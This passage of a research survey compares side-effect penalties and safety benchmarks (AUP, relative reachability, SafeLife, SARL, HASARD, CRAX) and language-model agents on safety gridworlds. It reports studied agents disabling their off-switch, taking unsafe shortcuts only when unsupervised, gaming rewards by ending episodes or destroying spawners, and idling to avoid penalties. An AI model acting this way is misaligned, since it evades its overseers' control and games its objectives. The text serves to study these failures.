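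The relative reachability agent in this experiment used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five boards if it used the stepwise baseline and absolute differences instead, so its two failures are evidence against the inaction baseline and the loss-only penalty, not against relative reachability in general.

Both versions of AUP used λ = 0.67, γ = 0.996 and 30 auxiliary rewards on every board. Turner and colleagues also varied these settings for the model-free version:

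- **Auxiliary rewards.** Five were enough, although random rewards contain no information about crates or people. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes together with the ability to pursue others.
- **Discount factor.** At low values of γ, the auxiliary returns depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even walking draws a large penalty. On the Options board, 0.996 worked best. Values closer to 1 did worse because the auxiliary returns took longer to learn.
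- **Penalty coefficient.** On the Options board, small values of λ let the side effect return. Above 1, the agent never reached the goal on any board.

The limit at 1 follows from the normalisation. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can earn no further auxiliary reward. Every Qᵢ(s, a) is then 0, and the ratio of Penalty to Scale is 1. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.

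Normalisation thus gives all boards of this kind the same upper limit on λ, whereas in the three rooms the limit varied with the length of the walk. The upper limit still depends on the units of the task reward, so it would be 50 if the goal were worth 50 points, as in the 2017 suite. Normalisation also does not fix the lower limit, the λ needed to prevent the damage.

### A real case of three rooms

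On the Correction board, the episode ends in a shutdown unless the agent disables its off-switch within two steps. The agent should leave the switch alone, even though this prevents it from reaching the goal.

The model-free version of AUP disables the off-switch because its penalty compares acting now with waiting one step and then acting as well as possible, and after one step the agent still has time to disable the switch. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250, and disabling it one step later is worth 249. The penalty is 1 out of a Scale of 249, or 0.4%. The planning version instead compares disabling the switch and then idling with idling throughout. Idling throughout ends in shutdown, so the difference is large.

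Turner and colleagues report that the model-free agent leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1, but at those values it never reaches the goal on the other boards. No single value of λ therefore works on all five boards, although each board has one that works. A designer who tuned λ for each board and published only the best results would have reported five passes. Turner and colleagues used one setting throughout, so the conflict appears in their results as a failure.

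### The future-task penalty

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) treats side effects as a problem because the owner may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. At the end of the task, the agent receives a bonus of β times the average of γⁿ over possible future goals, where n is the number of steps it would need to reach each goal from its final state. The bonus is lower if the agent has made those goals harder or impossible to reach, so it works like a penalty.

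On its own, this bonus would encourage the agent to save the sushi for future use. For each goal, the method therefore sets n to the larger of the number of steps needed from the agent's state and the number needed from the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Saving a dish that the customer would have eaten then adds nothing to the bonus.

Unlike the 2018 study, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent collect the full task reward, or 90% of it for an approximate version that uses a neural network. This rule needs no hidden safety score, so a designer could follow it in a new application. But it sets β separately for each board, so the result is evidence for method transfer.

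The table gives the average number of side effects (interferences for Sushi) per episode. In the last two columns, the agent collects coins among boxes that it can trap against walls.

| Training | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

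The exact calculation was perfect until a third box was added, when it could no longer run. The approximation ran on every board, but about a quarter to a third of the damage remained on those with several boxes.

The 2020 paper also describes a case where the stepwise baseline fails. An agent opens the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing more, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, which assumes the agent has done nothing since the start of the episode.

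Yet discounted relative reachability failed with that baseline when the vase was on a conveyor belt, and none of the 2020 boards repeats that test. The owner wants the agent to undo its action at the door but not at the belt. Other papers have kept the stepwise version, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

### What a pass is worth

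The best argument for small boards is that they isolate causes. In the relative reachability results, each of the three faulty designs failed on exactly one board, so the fault could be identified from the board. In a large game, a designer would see more broken objects and have to guess why. Leike and colleagues add that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such simple worlds is unlikely to be safe in complicated ones. A failure on these boards is therefore much more informative than a pass. They also warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but never prove that there is none.

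One weakness is that the same people often designed both the penalty and the tests. Krakovna and colleagues wrote the Sushi and belt environments to illustrate faults that their final design avoids. The box came from the 2017 suite, but four of the five people who wrote the 2018 paper had also worked on that suite. AUP does better here, since four of its five boards came from other papers. AUP's planning version passes the fifth, Correction, and its rival fails it. None of this implies bad faith, and a board written to explain a fault may explain it very well. But a designer who already knows the hazard can shape the penalty around it, so passing is weak evidence about hazards nobody thought of. For example, the stepwise baseline passed every board in both papers, and its failure appeared only when someone thought of the door test.

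Each board also contains only one hazard, whereas a real house has vases, people and off-switches at once. The model-free AUP results suggest that these may need different values of λ.

Finally, no boards were held out for testing. AUP used a single setting for five boards, which is closer to tuned-reward transfer than anything in the relative reachability study. However, the sweep over settings used those same boards, and the default γ is the value that worked best on one of them. A simple improvement would be to choose the settings on four boards, report the result on the fifth, and repeat this with each board in turn. Ideally, someone else would write the fifth board. Later tests of AUP in SafeLife, and of a calibrated version in unrelated domains, cover a wider range than these boards can.

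### Language models on the same boards

Çağatan and Zhao rebuilt the nine gridworlds as text for their 2026 study of language-model agents. The prompt showed the model the board, the symbol for its own position and the four moves, but did not mention goals, rewards or hazards. They left these out partly as a precaution, because the suite has been public since 2017 and the models' training data may have included descriptions of it. Four models played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world, without further training. Each cell in the table gives the average visible reward, then the hidden score.

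| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Side effects | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Tomato watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Boat race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
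| Lava world | −34.9 | −34.1 | −54.7 | −6.5 |

The gaps in the side-effects row are larger than they look, because the hidden score there can deduct at most 10 points. GPT-5-mini's average deduction of 6.4, the lowest of the four, means that it left the box stuck in at least 64% of episodes, compared with at least 95% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

Missing instructions explain some of the failures. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The Thinking model reached 48.4 without that instruction.

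They then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward in four of the worlds. Before training, all four scored near the bottom of the scale. The lava world was the clear success, with rewards rising in both training and validation. On the island, models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode and so avoids the penalty for wandering. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal instead. In the absent-supervisor world, the largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score.

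Further reinforcement learning therefore did not remove the failures in the worlds where the visible reward omits the hazard. Nor did several changes to the training:

- giving credit for single steps instead of whole episodes;
- a prompt that encouraged exploration;
- a memory of ten steps instead of two;
- a bonus for varied output, which had no effect when small and made the models incoherent when large.

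Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, since the models settle on a rewarding habit before trying the safe route. Poor exploration cannot fully explain the results for the absent supervisor. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the visible returns as 47 for the unsupervised shortcut and 41 for the detour, so even an agent that had explored everything would take the shortcut when unsupervised. If it took the detour whenever the supervisor was present, it would average 44 on the visible reward and 29 on the hidden score, close to the largest model's 40 and 25. Better exploration would bring a model closer to this unsafe policy, so the remedy has to come from a different reward or from other information.

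Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a warning after each dangerous step, and the models used the warnings to rewrite their own instructions, with no retraining. In the side-effects world, both reached a median hidden score of 43, compared with 35 when they reflected on the visible reward alone. In the boat race, reflecting on reward alone lowered Claude's median from 20 to −10. However, Gallego derived the warnings from the hidden score and gave them on the same boards used for the evaluation, and the 2017 standard excludes this kind of feedback. The study also tested no safety penalty, so it cannot show whether one would transfer.

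## Experiments on held-out generated levels

The hand-made suites contain so few boards that their designers held none back for testing. With a level generator, a tester can train an agent on some levels and test it on others that neither the agent nor the designer has seen.

### Generalisation as a sampling question

A generator defines a distribution of levels, meaning the levels it can produce and how often it produces each one. The tester draws N levels for training and fresh levels from the same distribution for testing, then measures the generalisation gap between the two sets.

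Testing a safety penalty requires measuring two gaps between training and held-out levels, one in task performance and one in damage. Suppose the household robot trains in 50 generated houses and memorises where each vase stands. In a new house it may still find the kitchen quickly but break a vase on the way, so the gap is small for task performance and large for damage. The tester also needs a second agent trained without the penalty, because a low damage score in new houses might have nothing to do with the penalty.

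Showing that failures are rare takes many test levels. A robot that breaks nothing in 100 new houses might still break something in 3% of houses, since a robot with that failure rate would get through 100 houses without breaking anything about one time in 20. If it breaks nothing in 1,000 houses, that figure falls to 0.3%. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses 1,000 sampled scenarios to derive probabilistic guarantees for agents in two simulated control tasks. Such guarantees apply only to the distribution from which the scenarios were sampled.

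The training runs are also a sample, usually a much smaller one than the levels. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on *CRAX*, a suite of simulated robot tasks, and calculated how uncertain the average score would have been with fewer seeds. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to have similar scores, so the interval looked narrower at three seeds than at 20. Testing one trained agent on a thousand fresh levels measures that agent precisely, but gives little information about how another agent trained with the same penalty would perform.

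### Procgen: how many training levels it takes

The classic measurements of the generalisation gap come from Procgen, 16 arcade games with generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, to train agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They then tested the agents on levels outside the training set. In almost all the games, agents trained on small sets did far better on those levels than on new ones. The gap shrank as the training sets grew, but closing it took as many as 10,000 levels.

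In many games, the training score also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. This is odd, because a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large set prepare the agent for the harder ones.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to finish one level to reach the next. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

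Running the full range of training sets takes a lot of computation, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels for the hard version of each game and 200 for the easy one. At 500 levels, the gap is still large in most games. In some of the others, it is small only because the agent plays badly on both training and held-out levels. Four years later, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reported that PPO still had significant gaps in all 16 games.

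Procgen measures only task performance. Its results show how many levels an agent may need before it stops relying on memory, but the games have no side effects to avoid and no penalty to test.

### SafeLife's game and its generator

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) combined generated levels with a hidden safety score. They worried that small hand-made environments might lead to "safety by overfitting", where a method is safe only on the boards its designers had in mind.

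The game takes place on a grid whose cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life. A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and others spread, so an agent that removes one living cell can set off changes far away.

The agent moves around the grid and can add or remove dots next to it. It earns 1 point for each red dot it removes, 3 for each blue goal cell it fills, and 1 for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect the score, but they are often fragile and close to the goals. Some levels also contain *spawners*, cells that keep producing new yellow dots at random.

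To make a still pattern, the generator finds a cell that would change at the next step and alters one of its neighbours, favouring changes that leave fewer unstable cells. It repeats this until nothing on the board would change and the board is full enough. Designers can adjust how dense and sprawling the pattern is. A similar procedure makes patterns that oscillate between two states. Patterns with a three-step cycle are also possible, but making them can take a significant share of the training time.

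### SafeLife's safety score

For testing, Wainwright and Eckersley generated 100 levels of each type and froze them, so that all researchers would use the same ones. Agents train on other levels from the same generator. The safety score for a level works as follows:

1. When the agent has finished, let the board run for another 1,000 steps and record how often each cell holds a green dot.
2. Do the same with a copy of the level in which the agent never acted.
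3. Calculate the *earth-mover distance* between the two records, which is the least total cost of turning one into the other by moving dots.

Moving a dot by d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the damage total, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. A missing or extra dot adds 1. The published results divide this total by the largest possible value for the level, and 0 means no damage. The same calculation for yellow dots measures how far the agent disturbed the random patterns. Because those patterns vary by chance, even an agent that leaves them alone scores about 0.1.

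Wainwright and Eckersley allow researchers to use this score only for testing, as with any hidden safety score. They also rule out training penalties that use part of it. For example, a penalty may not specifically target green cells, because the agent is supposed to work out for itself that they are harder to restore than yellow ones.

PPO agents without a penalty became good at the tasks within two million steps. The damage they caused fell by 30–50% early on, as they stopped moving about aimlessly, but further gains in skill did not make them safer.

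### The penalty results

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty. The agent loses λ whenever a cell changes from its starting state and regains λ if the cell returns to that state. Ignoring discounting, the total penalty for a level is λ times the number of cells that differ from their starting state when the agent leaves. The penalty excludes the agent's own position and the goal cells.

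In "append" tasks the agent fills blue cells, and in "prune" tasks it removes red dots. Levels are called "spawn" if they contain spawners and "still" otherwise. Each table entry gives the share of the task the agent completed, then the damage to green patterns and, for spawn levels, the disruption of yellow ones.

| λ | Append-still | Prune-still | Append-spawn | Prune-spawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
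| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.28 / 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.22 / 0.09 | 0.70 / 0.23 / 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.10 / 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.11 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | – | – |

On the still levels, the penalty works moderately well. At λ = 1.0, the agent causes about 30–40% less damage and completes most of what it completed before.

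The prune-spawn column is very different. At λ = 0.5, damage to green patterns falls from 0.28 to 0.23, but disruption of yellow patterns rises from 0.09 to 0.91. SafeLife's official safety score counts only green cells, so it would have improved. At λ = 1.5, disruption of yellow patterns drops back to 0.11 because the agent hardly does anything.

The cause is the starting-state baseline. A spawner keeps creating dots in empty cells, and the penalty counts each one as a change, although the agent did not cause it. If a spawner fills 20 empty cells, at λ = 0.5 the agent loses 10 points, as much as it earns by removing ten red dots. If the agent destroys the spawner early, it changes one cell and loses half a point. Wainwright and Eckersley report that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them run. The same fault had appeared on the Sushi board a year earlier.

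In the append-spawn levels, the agent trained with the same penalty at λ = 0.5 left the yellow patterns alone. Pruning may have taught the agent to remove things in general, but the experiment does not establish this. A designer who had checked only the append levels would have missed the problem.

The penalty did even worse on a third kind of task, in which the agent only has to reach the exit, past green oscillators and random yellow patterns.

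| λ | Levels completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

On the levels with oscillators, a coefficient one tenth the size of the one that suited the still levels stopped the agent from finishing and did not reduce the damage. Much of the board changes on its own in the oscillator levels, so the agent receives penalties and refunds that have little to do with its actions. It also has no memory and easily gets caught in loops. At λ = 0.1 it spent an average of 968 steps on each level, close to the limit of 1,000, so it had plenty of time to disturb the oscillators.

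### Were these levels really held out?

The agents did not train on the 100 benchmark levels, so the results are a fair test of whether they had memorised layouts. However, Wainwright and Eckersley used these same results to suggest λ = 1.0 as a good trade-off for the two still tasks, so the benchmark levels don't count as held out for evaluating that choice.

The resulting bias is probably small, since the comparison covered only five values of λ. Designers can easily avoid it by generating two fresh batches of levels, choosing λ on one and reporting results on the other.

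At λ = 1.0, the agent completed only 29% of either task once spawners were present. This was the larger problem, and a second batch of still levels would not have revealed it. The comparison across level types is a small test of whether a tuned reward transfers, and the penalty failed it. Later tests of AUP in SafeLife are more informative because AUP does not penalise the agent for what a spawner does.

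Each row of the results also comes from a single trained agent, which played each of the 100 levels ten times. On the prune-still levels, performance rises from 0.49 to 0.53 when λ increases from 1.5 to 2.0, although a heavier penalty should hardly help with the task. Differences of this size may well be due to the training seed. The jump from 0.09 to 0.91 is much harder to attribute to the seed, and it has a known mechanism.

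### SARL: one setting for four tasks

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tried to separate safety from the task. They trained two agents. The "safe agent" has no task and learns only to keep side effects low. The main agent learns the task, and its training objective includes an extra term:

β × (distance between the two agents' action probabilities)

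If the safe agent would almost never step left in some position, the main agent is penalised for doing so often. SARL closely resembles a reward penalty, but its term enters the learning objective directly and does not change the reward. The coefficient β plays the same role as λ.

The separation lets a designer train the safe agent once and reuse it. Miret and colleagues trained safe agents on still levels, then used them without further training to guide new main agents on dynamic levels, where the patterns change. They also used a safe agent trained on the prune-still levels to guide a main agent on an append task. On the dynamic prune levels, main agents with a reused safe agent did about as well as those whose safe agent had trained alongside them. On the dynamic append levels, main agents with a reused safe agent took longer and completed slightly less of the task.

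For comparison, they also trained agents with the 2019 penalty at λ = 0.3. On the dynamic prune levels, these agents caused very little damage, but only because they did little at all and failed to solve the task. All versions of SARL did better on those levels. On the other three tasks, the 2019 penalty was roughly competitive with SARL.

The test used 100 levels that did not appear in training. All four tasks used the same settings, with β at 0.01 when both agents trained together and 0.005 with a borrowed safe agent. Sharing settings is a stricter test than tuning each task separately, but two features of the design weaken it.

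Every 100,000 training steps, Miret and colleagues tested the current agent on the 100 levels, and they reported the version that finished fastest. The agent never learned from those levels, but using them to choose the version biases the reported speed. If 50 versions were equally good and each measurement of their speed had an independent random error of about 20 steps, the fastest would look about 45 steps better than it really is. This bias affects speed most directly, and it affects the safety results only as far as speed and damage are related.

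The other is the choice of β. Miret and colleagues say that the results depend strongly on the settings and that they present what they judged to be the best cases. They made that judgement after seeing results on all four tasks, so no task was left to test whether the chosen β would work on a new one. The study supports the claim that a single setting can serve four related tasks, but a designer who had tuned β on only one of them might have picked a different value.

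### Generated safety benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks generate far more levels. HASARD, a set of six tasks built on the video game Doom, starts each episode from a random arrangement. CRAX also randomises its layouts, and its agents train for 500 million steps. Neither suite reports separate results for held-out levels, which are less necessary here because an agent can hardly memorise so many layouts. But both suites include agents trained with a fixed penalty coefficient, and their results show that generating more levels solves little.

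In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tried four coefficients on the easiest version of each task. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and should avoid harmful ones. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at enemies and should spare bystanders. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down into a cave and should avoid long falls. Each cell gives the reward, then the damage, in units that differ between tasks.

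| λ | Remedy Rush | Collateral Damage | Precipice Plunge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 / 50 | 110 / 41 | 610 / 408 |
| 0.5 | 57 / 23 | 87 / 33 | 442 / 399 |
| 1.0 | 18 / 6 | 65 / 25 | 197 / 2 |
| 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 9 | 203 / 1 |

At λ = 2.0, the agent in Remedy Rush no longer attempts the task, while the one in Collateral Damage still kills about nine bystanders per episode. An algorithm that adjusts λ during training reduced that number to about five, with a reward of 43, so nine was not the best possible result. In Precipice Plunge, almost all the fall damage disappears as λ rises from 0.5 to 1.0. The three rooms in the theory section have the same conflict, but this benchmark was not built to show it.

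For their main experiments, Tomilin and colleagues used λ = 1.0, a value they describe as arbitrary, and trained new agents on each of three difficulty levels. In Remedy Rush, the agent earned 28 on the first level and 0.01 on the second and third, which have more harmful items and lights that go out at intervals. In a fourth task, Detonator's Dilemma, the agent shoots explosive barrels near bystanders, and its damage rose from 8 to 16 to 20 over the three levels. As the difficulty increased, the same coefficient became too high for Remedy Rush and too low for Detonator's Dilemma.

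CRAX defines an agent as safe if its damage stays below 25 per episode. With a fixed coefficient of λ = 1.0, agents met that limit in seven of eight tasks at the first difficulty level, three at the second and two at the third. Results from the first level alone would have given a designer good reason to keep that coefficient.

Agents whose λ adjusted automatically during training met the limit in all eight tasks at the second and third levels, so any extra danger in the harder levels did not make the limit unachievable. In one task, for instance, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the ground. The agents often met the limit by giving up on the task, and the six-legged robot earned no reward at the third level.

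### When fresh levels share the same blind spot

An agent can learn the wrong goal and still pass a test with unlimited fresh levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese in a generated maze. In most training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner. In those mazes, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does as well as one that has learned to find cheese, and it will also pass a test on fresh mazes from the same generator.

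A few mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not correct this. If these mazes make up a share α of training and the return lies between 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. At α = 0.01, training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible return may still produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with new levels drawn throughout training, so memorising levels does not explain the results. In two of their three games, agents pursued the wrong goal until the two goals differed in about 10% of training levels. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this.

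A safety penalty has the same weakness. If a generator nearly always puts vases on rugs, a robot may learn to avoid rugs and do well in fresh houses, even though it would break a vase on bare floor. If 1% of houses have such a vase, a test on 100 fresh houses has a 37% chance of including none. Even if one is included, it will barely affect the average. Testers can avoid this problem by generating the rare houses separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took this approach, evaluating their agents on 256 levels in which the cheese was usually away from the corner.

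Changing the training also helps. The preferred methods look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best return and train on those more often. The strongest version remained robust even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it needed a program to calculate the best return for each level. These methods also assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels, which is exactly what is in doubt for a side-effect penalty. If the penalty misses some kind of damage, the agent does not appear to fall short on levels where it causes that damage, so the damage does not make the search more likely to select them.

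### What the generator holds fixed

Testing on new levels can rule out memorised layouts as the reason an agent does well. This is worth checking because Procgen agents trained on a few hundred levels overfit to them. But the new levels still share everything the generator's designers fixed in advance. SafeLife's cells always follow Conway's rules, so testing on more of its levels cannot show how a penalty would behave where broken things never grow back, or where they always do.

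The kinds of hazard are fixed too. SafeLife's benchmark contains still patterns, oscillators and spawners because its designers wrote code for those. Patterns that repeat every three steps are scarce because they are slow to generate.

The safety score uses one definition of damage for the 100 benchmark levels of each type. On the prune-spawn levels, that definition did not count the destruction of nearly all the yellow patterns. The researchers noticed only because they had calculated a second score. In a new domain, designers would not know which kind of damage their first score omitted.

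The most useful failures in these experiments appeared when designers changed the kind of level (spawners in SafeLife, darkness in HASARD, more restricted feet in CRAX). More levels of the original kind would not have revealed any of these failures. A stronger way to use a generator is therefore to choose λ with some of the generator's features switched off, then train new agents with those features switched on and λ unchanged.

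## A penalty tuned on one task and applied to three others

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tuned a penalty on one SafeLife task and used the same settings on three others. The penalty was a new version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in the agent's ability to earn other rewards.

### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

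The design comes from research on game-playing agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a collection of Atari games for testing learning algorithms. The researchers adjusted their algorithms' settings on five games, including Space Invaders, then ran the algorithms on 50 other games drawn at random from a longer list. The random draw prevents anyone from picking test games that resemble the tuning games.

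Later work often dropped the split between tuning games and test games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that some researchers had chosen their settings using the whole collection, and others had optimised them separately for each game. The standard collection has only about 60 games, so a method can overfit to the collection itself. Machado and colleagues recommended restoring the split.

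Machado and colleagues also describe how rescaling rewards helps settings carry over between Atari games, whose scores differ enormously. Most agents do this, for example by dividing every reward by the first non-zero reward they receive, or by keeping only each reward's sign. A designer who adds a safety penalty to such an agent has to rescale the task reward before subtracting the penalty, because the sign of the total retains little information about the penalty's size. This problem doesn't arise in SafeLife, where a red dot is worth 1 point in every level that has one, so a good result there isn't evidence that the same λ would work if the units of reward changed.

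### How the penalty is built

In the 2019 gridworld experiments, each auxiliary reward gave every state of the board its own random value. A SafeLife level has millions of states, far too many for an agent to learn such a reward. Turner and colleagues instead derived a single auxiliary reward from what the agent sees:

1. **Explore.** The agent takes random actions for 100,000 steps and stores pictures of the game screen.
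2. **Compress.** An *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, trains on shrunken greyscale copies of these pictures. Its first half, the *encoder*, reduces each picture to one number. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
3. **Learn values.** A second network trains for a million steps to predict how much auxiliary reward the agent can still earn after each possible action.
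4. **Learn the task.** A new agent trains for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus λ times the penalty. The penalty is the absolute difference between the predicted value of the chosen action and that of doing nothing.

During the last stage, λ rises steadily from 0.001 to its final value, so the agent learns the task first and then has time to find less damaging ways of doing it. If the penalty were heavy from the start, the agent would avoid it by doing nothing and never learn the task.

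As in the gridworlds, the penalty relies on damage changing what the agent can earn under almost any reward, and nothing in the procedure refers to green cells. Turner and colleagues proved a related result for the average over many auxiliary rewards with values between 0 and 1. If the agent can reliably move between two states in one step, in either direction, the returns it can earn from them differ by less than 1 on average. For states without such a connection, the difference can approach 1/(1 − γ), or about 33 at the discount factor used here, 0.97. So a step to the left should draw only a small penalty, while destroying a pattern may draw a large one.

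The theorem gives limited reassurance. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), one referee pointed out that the limit of 1 does not cover moves with uncertain outcomes. The referee also noted that nothing in the theory shows that the penalty for real damage is large. The experiments also used one auxiliary reward, not an average over many.

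The paper's first public version, from June 2020, gives the final value of λ as 0.01 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix. For an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the largest possible penalty for a single action is about 0.32 points at λ = 0.01, which is less than the agent earns by removing one red dot. At λ = 0.1 it is about 3.2 points, which is more than the agent earns by filling a goal cell. Anyone testing the same λ in another environment would need to know which value to use.

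### One set of settings, four tasks

Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on append-still-easy, where the agent fills blue cells among a few green patterns that stay still, and then used them on all four tasks. In each run, the agent trained on eight generated levels in random order and was tested on the same levels.

The comparison is with PPO agents that trained on the task reward alone. These are the results in the final version of the paper:

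| Task | Difference from the tuning task | Difference in training | Damage as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | None, as the settings came from here | None | 27.8% |
| Prune-still-easy | The agent removes red dots | None | About 75% |
| Append-still | More green cells | 1 million extra steps | 63% |
| Append-spawn | More green cells, and spawners | 2 million steps on the tuning task first | 39% |

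The penalty reduced damage on every task, but by less on each of the three new tasks than on the one used for tuning. With the penalty, agents earned less reward than PPO's agents on append-still, but 111% of PPO's reward on append-spawn.

The higher reward is surprising because the penalty only subtracts from the reward. Turner and colleagues use this result to answer Wainwright and Eckersley's speculation that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance. They argue that this may be true for an agent that has learned the task perfectly, but real agents have not, and the penalty might act as a shaping reward that helps them learn. If so, the benefit could also vary between tasks, and reward did fall on append-still.

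The three new tasks are not equally informative. Append-still has the same goal and the same kinds of cell as the tuning task. Only prune-still-easy changes the goal without adding anything else, and the penalty removed only a quarter of the damage there. In a post also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner lists as an open question why AUP did far better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, although append-spawn looks much harder.

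### What the extra training does to the test

All agents trained for an extra million steps on append-still because they needed longer to reach stable performance. The comparison with PPO is therefore fair, but training length was one setting that changed from the tuning task.

The training for append-spawn is a bigger complication. Agents trained on append-still-easy for their first 2 million steps and on append-spawn for the remaining 3 million. For AUP, the encoder and the value network trained on both tasks, and the agent then trained with the penalty for 2 million steps on append-still-easy, the tuning task, and 1.9 million on append-spawn. More than half of its penalised training was therefore on the task where λ was already known to work.

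PPO's agents had the same head start, so the head start alone can't explain the gap between PPO and AUP. But an AUP agent may have already learned to act carefully on the easier levels before it was trained on append-spawn. Part of the 39% would then come from the policy it carried over, not from the penalty's effect in levels with spawners. Pretraining all agents without a penalty and introducing it only on append-spawn could separate these two effects.

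Turner and colleagues did not include prune-spawn, where agents trained with the simple 2019 penalty had destroyed nearly all the yellow patterns. AUP's stepwise baseline should handle spawners better, but the append-spawn damage score doesn't show whether the agents left the spawners and the yellow patterns alone, because it counts only green cells.

### How far the numbers moved between versions

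The first version, from June 2020, reported a much larger effect on the tuning task, where AUP did less than 5% of PPO's damage, compared with 27.8% in the final version. On append-spawn, the first version reported that AUP did 46% of PPO's damage and earned 131% of its reward, compared with 39% and 111% in the final version. The first version also said that AUP matched PPO's reward on append-still, but in the final version AUP earned less.

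The larger number of runs is a likely reason. For the first version, Turner and colleagues ran three trials per task, each with a fresh set of eight levels. Turner's post describes four sets of levels with three training seeds on each, or 12 runs, and reports a lot of variation between the sets. Even 12 runs cover only 32 levels of each task. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the different methods' ranges of results overlapped heavily in several of the main charts.

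A change of this size on the task used for tuning is a reason to be cautious about the other figures. For instance, the difference between 63% and 75% is too small to show that the penalty transfers better to append-still than to prune-still-easy. The finding that the penalty helped on all four tasks is more secure, because the direction of the effect was the same in both versions.

### The simple penalty as a rival

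Turner and colleagues also trained agents with SafeLife's simple penalty on changed cells. Comparing AUP with this penalty is useful because an unpenalised agent is easy to beat on safety.

On prune-still-easy and append-still, the simple penalty led to less damage than AUP did. This is unsurprising because nothing in these levels changes unless the agent changes it, so a penalty on all change comes close to directly penalising what the hidden safety score measures.

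Another reason for the low damage on append-still is that, in the June version, the agents with the simple penalty usually did nothing. They used an average of 843 of the 1,001 steps allowed and earned much less reward than the PPO agents. On append-spawn, they wandered and usually earned no reward.

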